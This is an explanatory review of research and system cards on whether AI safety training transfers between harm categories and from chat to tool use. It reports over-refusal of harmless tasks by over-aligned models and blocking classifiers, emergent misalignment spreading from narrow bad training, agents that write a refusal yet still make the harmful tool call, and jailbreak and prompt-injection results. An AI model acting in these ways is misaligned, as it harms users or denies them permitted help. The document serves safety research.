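In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether refusals learned in chat carry over to tool calls. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, one tool, which fetches the text of a web page. They paired each of 296 harmful requests from HarmBench with the address of a real page on the topic, and the model could fetch the page or reply without it. For comparison, they also asked the models to summarize each page.

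They then fine-tuned each model on 80 other HarmBench requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. None of these examples involved a tool. Training lasted only about 60 steps. The table shows how often each model called the tool.

| Model | Harmful requests, before → after | Harmless summaries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100% → 95.9% |
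| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% |

In the first three models, training on written refusals clearly reduced harmful tool calls while preserving almost all harmless ones. The smallest reduction, 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, was about five standard errors, although each model had only one training run. The transfer was incomplete, since these models still fetched the page for 28% to 51% of harmful requests.

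The other results are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmless calls. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool, so a test with only harmful requests would have made them look perfectly safe. Qwen began to produce repeated tool-call tokens, so its rise to 99.0% reflects a broken model rather than interference from the refusals. All 80 harmless training answers were plain text, which may be why some models called the tool less often or not at all. In the image experiment, too, harmless examples worked best when they matched the form of the task.

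An agent can refuse a request in writing and still make the harmful tool call. Before fine-tuning, 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. This matters little when the tool only reads a page, but if the tool sends money, the refusal would not stop the payment.

Holding back the call does not guarantee safety either, because the model can answer from what it already knows. Nawal and colleagues therefore add up the harm from both routes:

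P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call).

Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to all of those requests and to 64.5% of the rest, so its total harm rate was 0.078 × 1 + 0.922 × 0.645, or about 67%. A test that counted only harm after a tool call would have put the rate at about 8%. For the fine-tuned models, the researchers report only how often they called the tool, so the size of the fall in harmful answers is unknown.

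They also looked for a link between refusing and calling by steering each model along its refusal direction. Compared with steering along a random direction, this lowered the rate of harmful calls by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal training had reduced harmful calls in the same order, most in Mistral-Nemo and least in Llama-3.1-8B, so steering might help a developer predict how well chat refusals will transfer to tools. However, three models are too few to establish this, and the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each. In Qwen, steering raised the call rate by 11.9 points.

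Both the training and the test requests came from HarmBench, so they probably covered many of the same harm categories. The experiment therefore shows transfer from chat to tool use, but not from one harm category to another. The test on harmless requests was also easy, because few models would think a request for a summary was harmful. For another part of the study, the researchers had written harmless requests, such as fact-checking or educational tasks, on the same dangerous topics. Those would have been a better test of over-refusal in the fine-tuned models.

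### Changes of subject and changes of task

Nawal and colleagues also studied which part of a harmful request makes a model withhold tool calls. They used 147 requests that they could split into a topic, such as a controlled substance; an operation, such as explaining how to produce it; and a phrase asking for detail. Replacing the operation with a neutral one, such as describing the substance, raised the call rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Replacing the topic raised it by 8 points, and removing the phrase about detail raised it by 7. The edits also changed how natural and how specific some requests were, so the 19 points don't reflect the operation alone. Still, the operation seems to have mattered more than the topic.

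Research on harmful training data suggests something similar. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on 4,100 bad answers and tested it on all 12, which produced a full transfer matrix for harmful data. They repeated this with three open models and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent, so broken output did not affect the rates.

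Misalignment usually spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, even when the subject was different. For instance, a model trained on bad medical tutoring would tend to give bad tutoring in finance too. Changing the task reduced the spread much more than changing the subject did. Advice and tutoring were an exception, since training on bad data for either one strongly affected the other. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because both can involve telling the user directly what to do.

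Real subjects and tasks are hard to compare precisely, so the researchers also built an artificial version by training a small language model from scratch on sequences of symbols. A "domain" determines which items appear in a sequence and how they follow one another. A "task" determines which items the model should output, and each task has two valid answers, such as the last item or the first. The researchers first trained the model to give one kind of answer everywhere, then trained it for 10 steps to give the other kind on one task in one domain. They called the second kind misaligned, although it is not harmful.

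| Task tested | Rise in "misaligned" answers across five domains, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choose an unrepeated or a repeated item (the trained task) | 84 to 93 |
| Choose the most or least frequent item | 59 to 78 |
| Choose the last or first item | 28 to 39 |
| Two tasks with more complex rules about position | 11 to 21 |
| Choose the majority item or another one | about 0 |

On the trained task, the new behaviour spread almost completely to every domain, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. Its spread to other tasks ranged from mostly complete to none. In a second artificial world, the behaviour also spread to two domains that the model had not seen at any stage of training, rising by 21 to 37 points on the trained task.

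Safety data plausibly follows a similar pattern, because fine-tuning changes the parameters in the same way whether the new answers are harmful or safe. If a model uses much of the same computation for a task whatever the subject, changing that computation should affect every subject. Training a model to refuse hacking tasks that involve tools might then protect against biology tasks that involve tools better than training it to refuse written hacking questions protects against hacking with tools. This is consistent with the failure of text refusals to stop image models from drawing boxes.

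But the same study contains evidence against the analogy. Askin and colleagues took the misaligned models and fine-tuned them on good answers from one combination of subject and task. Almost any combination brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, even when the task differed from the one that had caused the misalignment. The effects of good data therefore spread across tasks more easily than the effects of bad data. The models had already had extensive safety training, so the good answers may have revived old behaviour instead of teaching something new. A developer adding a harm category that earlier training did not cover might not see such easy transfer.

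Refusals may also spread differently from bad advice because they can have the same wording in any task, while bad tutoring and a bad summary have little wording in common. All four tasks in the study produce text, so it did not test a change as large as the one from chat to tools.

The distinction between subject and task does not always predict how much transfer occurs, either. In another experiment, a model learned from a teacher model that the researchers had misaligned on medical tutoring. The student gave misaligned answers to 65.2% of medical tutoring prompts. The rate fell to 45.2% when the subject changed to finance, but rose to 74.8% when the task changed from medical tutoring to medical advice. Medical advice may offer more opportunities for harmful answers. To predict transfer, a developer should therefore consider how similar two tasks are and how much harm each allows, as well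 as whether they have the same label.

### Training on harmful tool tasks

Developers can train on tool tasks directly instead of relying on transfer from chat. *AgentAlign* is a dataset for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues say that an earlier dataset, ToolAlign, mostly covers requests for information and leaves out actions such as sending emails or downloading software.

Zhang and colleagues built their dataset from 8 harm categories, divided into 64 subcategories. A language model generated short chains of actions that could cause each kind of harm, such as searching the web and then managing files. The researchers kept 240 plausible chains and replaced each abstract action with specific simulated tools. With another prompt, they turned each chain into a harmful request. They also used the same chains to generate harmless requests, including borderline ones about security testing and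 medical research, so the two sets involve similar actions.

The final dataset has 4,956 harmful requests with refusals, 9,783 harmless tasks, and 4,010 ordinary tool tasks from other collections. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals. Another model carried out the harmless tasks in the simulated environment, and the training examples show each step.

*AgentAlign* fine-tuned three open models on this data and tested them on 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks and 176 matching harmless ones. Liu and colleagues later repeated the training for two of the models to compare *AgentAlign* with their own method. In the table, lower scores are better for harmful tasks and higher scores for harmless ones.

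| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful task score | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, before training | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| Ministral-8B, original training | 79.5% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 63.3% |
| Ministral-8B, repeated training | 82.4% | 9.5% | 2.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 21.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original training | 85.8% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 64.2% |
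| Qwen2.5-7B, repeated training | 90.3% | 1.4% | 11.9% | 20.7% |
| Functionary-Small, before training | 52.8% | 21.7% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| Functionary-Small, original training | 88.6% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 53.5% |

In both the original experiment and the repeat, the training data made models refuse harmful tasks far more often. Qwen also became better at harmless tasks in the original experiment, probably because much of the data consists of worked examples of tool use, but in the repeat its score on harmless tasks fell by more than half.

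Liu and colleagues think that the repeated version of Qwen was over-aligned, but refusals explain only a small part of the loss. Their starting score for Qwen was 52.8%, so refusing 11.9% of the harmless tasks would have lowered it to about 47% if it had done the rest as well as before. On the harmless tasks it attempted, it scored only 23.1%. The training seems to have damaged its ability to use tools, perhaps because the two groups used different settings. This also makes its score of 1.4% on harmful tasks look better than it should, because a model that uses tools badly will fail at harmful tasks too.

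Zhang and colleagues also retrained Qwen without parts of the data. Without the harmful requests, most of the gain in safety disappeared. Without their harmless tasks, the model's score on harmless AgentHarm tasks dropped from 64.2% to about 35%, and it refused more of them. Leaving out the ordinary tasks from other collections had a smaller effect, but it moderately increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. This last change added no refusals to the data, but it raised the harmful share from 26% to 34%. An agent's caution therefore depends on the proportion of refusals in its training data as well as their number.

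Prompt instructions can interact with this training. Before training, telling Ministral-8B in its prompt to refuse harmful requests raised its refusal rate only from 0.0% to 0.6%. After training, the same instruction raised it from 79.5% to 88.6%, but refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from 2.8% to 18.2%. Developers should test the safety mixture with the instructions the agent will use.

### Transfer to other agent tests

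Liu and colleagues also tested their *AgentAlign* models on Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments and covers 8 kinds of risk. They reported refusals separately for cases that require the agent to act in an environment and for text-only cases.

| Model | Refusals in environment cases, before → after | Refusals in text cases, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 17.4% → 29.5% | 36.7% → 74.7% |
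| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% → 24.0% | 54.0% → 77.4% |

The training data consisted of tool tasks, but the refusal rate rose much more in the text cases. If only the form of the task mattered, the environment cases should have improved more. A possible explanation is that the harmful requests in *AgentAlign* have an obvious purpose, so the model can refuse at the start, while in an environment the danger may appear only after the agent has begun. Training on immediate refusals would then help with openly harmful text requests but would not teach the agent when to stop partway through a task. The refusal rate may also understate the gain in the environment cases, since it does not count agents that avoided the hazard and finished the job safely.

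These results combine all kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues also break down their AgentHarm results by category, but whenever they trained a model on harmful requests, they included all 8 of the dataset's harm categories. A category might have improved because of its own examples or because of examples from the others, and the scores alone don't show which. An agent could also score well on safety in a category because it is bad at that kind of task.

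### Varying one harm category in an agent

None of the training experiments on agents described here changes the share of one harm category while keeping the data for the others fixed. Nawal and colleagues used one fixed set of chat refusals, and Zhang and colleagues removed all the harmful requests at once. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning could have different effects, because it can score the agent's actions and so penalise a harmful tool call even when the agent also writes a refusal.

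An experiment with four training runs could separate the effect of the harm category from the effect of the task's form. All the runs would start from the same model and use the same basic mixture of safety data and harmless tool tasks.

| Training run | Data added to the basic mixture |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Cyber tasks with tools | 600 harmful tool tasks with refusals |
| Cyber questions in chat | The same 600 requests, without tools, with the same refusals |
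| Harmless comparison | 600 ordinary tool tasks |

The researchers would then test each model on cyber and biology requests, both in chat and with tools. If training on cyber tool tasks reduced harm on biology tool tasks, the benefit would have transferred between categories. If training on cyber chat questions reduced harm on cyber tool tasks, it would have transferred from chat to tools. Comparing these two effects would show whether changing the subject or the format reduces the benefit more. The harmless comparison would show how much of any change came from longer training on tool tasks.

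Each test would need matching harmless tasks, scored separately for how often the agent refuses them and how well it completes the ones it attempts. A fifth run could add cyber examples in which the agent does only the harmless part of a task. These examples are more likely than refusals alone to cause interference, which in this case would mean that the agent attempts more harmful biology tasks.

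The AgentHarm set used by Zhang and colleagues is too small to measure effects on individual categories of harm. Its 176 harmful tasks average 16 per category, so a refusal rate of 50% in one category would have a standard error of at least 12 percentage points. Some tasks are also variants of each other, since the full benchmark has 440 tasks based on 110 originals. With 200 distinct tasks per category, the standard error for a fall in the harm rate from 20% to 10% would be about 3.5 points if the two results were independent. Researchers would also have to repeat each training run with several random seeds.

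## What developers report about released models

A system card is a report on how a developer tested a new model's abilities and safety. In many cards, developers compare the new model with earlier ones by harm category and report how often it refuses harmless requests. These models are far larger than the ones researchers usually retrain in experiments.

If a system card shows that a new model is safer on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance than the model before it, that result doesn't show that the biology data caused the decline, because developers change many things between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes since the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, that range from the mix of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also added training against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals,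 and safety training for users under 18.

The tests also change between models. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. For the newer card, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split one category and merged two others. Unless Anthropic also retested Opus 4.6 on the new set, a difficult new category could have lowered the average even if the two models behaved the same way.

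The choice of prompts can favour the newer model. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around real conversations in which its existing models had not responded ideally. Suppose two models each answer 5% of requests badly, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 95%, although they are equally safe.

### OpenAI's comparison of safe completions and refusals

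In OpenAI's paper on safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues avoided most of these problems in one experiment. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data the same.

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request and OpenAI's written policy for that harm category, reasons about the policy and writes an answer. A second model removes unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the combined safety and helpfulness score described earlier. More severe violations lower the safety score further, while a direct answer, a safer alternative or a well-explained refusal can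 all raise the helpfulness score.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused if the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, refusal depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so the model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. If the refusal-trained version was trained on the old policy, some of the difference between the two versions could come from the policy rather than the training method.

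The researchers tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. About 67% of the requests were illicit, 14% hateful, 9% erotic and 10% about sensitive information, which includes personal data, defamation and political influence. They also classified the intent of each request as benign, malicious or dual-use (unclear).

The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the other two kinds. By category, safety improved most clearly on dual-use illicit requests and malicious hateful ones, and it stayed about the same or improved on erotic and sensitive requests. It fell slightly only on malicious illicit requests. Yuan and colleagues argue that these extra failures were probably less severe, since the safe-completion version's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

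OpenAI also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 was safer in all four categories, with overall gains of 9 points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. The largest gains were on dual-use illicit requests and on malicious illicit, erotic and hateful ones. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so, as with system card results, the gains can't be attributed to the safety training alone.

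The safe-completion version also scored higher on helpfulness, which was rated from 1 to 4 for safe answers only. It gained more than a point on malicious requests and a smaller amount on benign and dual-use ones. A bare refusal scores 1, so adding safety advice or an alternative raises the score even if the model still declines.

A separate biology test used 620 prompts, some of them harmless. The two controlled versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of the unsafe answers, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm.

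Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions when they judged answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-training answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-training answer more helpful in 30%.

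Yuan and colleagues changed the training method for every category at once, so their experiment does not measure transfer between categories. But it does show that changing the training method can make a model safer in one category and slightly less safe in another, even when the amount of safety data stays the same. A similar pattern in a system card might therefore come from how the developer scored the answers rather than from the mix of safety data.

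### Scores by category from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI strengthened its cyber and biology safeguards for the GPT-5.6 family, which it released in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as having High capability in both areas, a level that requires special safeguards. OpenAI's August update compares the family with earlier models on the Production Benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of each model's responses that were safe. The GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 columns are for the Instant models.

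| Type of request | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5, first version | GPT-5.5, May update | GPT-5.5, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 90.1 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 93.4 | 95.7 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Extremism | 94.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Hate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 84.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
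| Gore | 81.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 88.8 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 point higher than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on safety for nonviolent illicit requests, but 3.7 points lower on extremism, 6.2 lower on gore and 5.6 lower on sexual content. These three declines could be cited as evidence of interference from the new cyber and biology safeguards.

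The evidence for that is weak. The extremism scores match 50, 49 and 48 safe responses out of 53, so the decline may be a difference of only two answers. Scores for gore and sexual content changed by 15 to 19 points between the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant and its May update, so large changes between releases are normal on this test. Sol is also the flagship of a new family, not an update of GPT-5.5 Instant.

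The main cyber improvements in GPT-5.6 may have been outside the model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes improvements to its system-level safeguards, including new classifiers that detect cyber abuse. OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks without such safeguards, according to the Astra card, so the classifiers should not affect these scores.

OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change. The August table partly avoids this problem by listing several models side by side, but its scores can't be combined with the GPT-6 Astra results into one series.

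### GPT-6 Astra and the latest Claude Opus models

OpenAI strengthened GPT-6 Astra's own cyber refusals and its external safeguards. Anthropic describes its changes in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and in the earlier card for Claude Opus 5. The table compares each model with the one before it.

| Models compared | Cyber and biology safeguards | Other harm categories | Harmless and dual-use requests |
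|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Refusal of cyber jailbreaks rose from 59% to 91.5% | As safe or safer | Fewer needless refusals and caveats |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | Same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that users may search source code for vulnerabilities | Comparable | Over-refusal among the lowest of recent models |
| Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | Expanded biology safeguards, and a wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks | Worse on illegal substances, surveillance and influence operations; similar on child safety and mental health | Rarely refused harmless requests; helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more than any other model tested |

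Astra is the best case here for studying the side effects of cyber training because the model itself became much more likely to refuse. OpenAI reports no statistically significant loss in any other category, although the score for hateful requests with images fell. Astra also had high refusal rates in a set of jailbreak tests that covered biology and violence as well as cybersecurity. However, OpenAI also improved other parts of the training, which could have hidden some interference from the cyber data.

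OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A legitimate security researcher with a flagged account may therefore see a higher refusal rate than the average figures. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

The Opus 5.5 results look more like interference. In multi-turn tests, the model became safer on biological weapons and less safe on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's executive summary gives the direction of these changes but not their size. The model's abilities also changed, and a version with reduced safety training was better than Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated influence campaign. A more capable model can give more useful answers to harmful requests, which a judge may be more likely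 to count as harmful even if the model complies no more often.

In agent tests of malicious cybersecurity requests, Opus 5.5 without its additional safeguards refused less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. But Anthropic also widened the safety margin of its cyber safeguards, and said it was still working to reduce false positives. A user with a harmless security question could therefore be blocked more often, even though the model itself refused less often.

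### Model refusals and external classifiers

An external classifier checks requests or answers and can block them or send them to another model. Like the biosecurity filter described earlier, it does not change the main model's parameters, but it may still block harmless requests. Tests through a public service measure the model and its classifiers together, while OpenAI's benchmarks measure the model alone.

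Whether safeguards are on also affects ability scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, but comparably with them. Testing only with safeguards on would have hidden most of the change in the model.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models make it possible to measure the effect of classifiers directly. The two models in each pair share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but Fable has stricter cyber and biology safeguards so that anyone can use it. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an Opus model answers instead. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

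The clearest developer statement that a safeguard in one field affected work in another concerns Fable 5.1. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, software blogger paddo (2026) reports that Anthropic published scores for Fable and Mythos in the same table, with a footnote about the difference. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

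Since the two models have identical parameters, safety training can't explain this gap. The 5.1 points measure lost performance, not the rate of false refusals, because the model that takes over after a block may still complete some of the tasks. Passing requests to another model also creates a safety risk. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model.

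Developers can adjust classifiers separately for each field. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If all blocks were in these two fields, these rounded figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. But the totals include blocks of harmful requests, so they can't be used to calculate a false refusal rate for either field.

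Changing what the classifiers allow can have a similar effect. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's card, thezvi writes that the classifiers for Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than Fable's, partly because they allow source code analysis. Anthropic also chose not to train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, which made the model less dangerous without teaching it to refuse more.

### A possible side effect of safety training

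Claude Opus 4.8 was reportedly somewhat worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the model card, thezvi says the likely reason is that Anthropic removed training on such attacks to avoid making the model dishonest.

If that is right, training for one kind of safe behaviour had damaged another, and removing that training improved the second but weakened the first. However, honesty is not a harm category in the way that cyber or biological misuse is, and the explanation is a commentator's inference. A developer could test it by training two copies of the same model, one with the prompt-injection data and one without, and comparing them on both behaviours.
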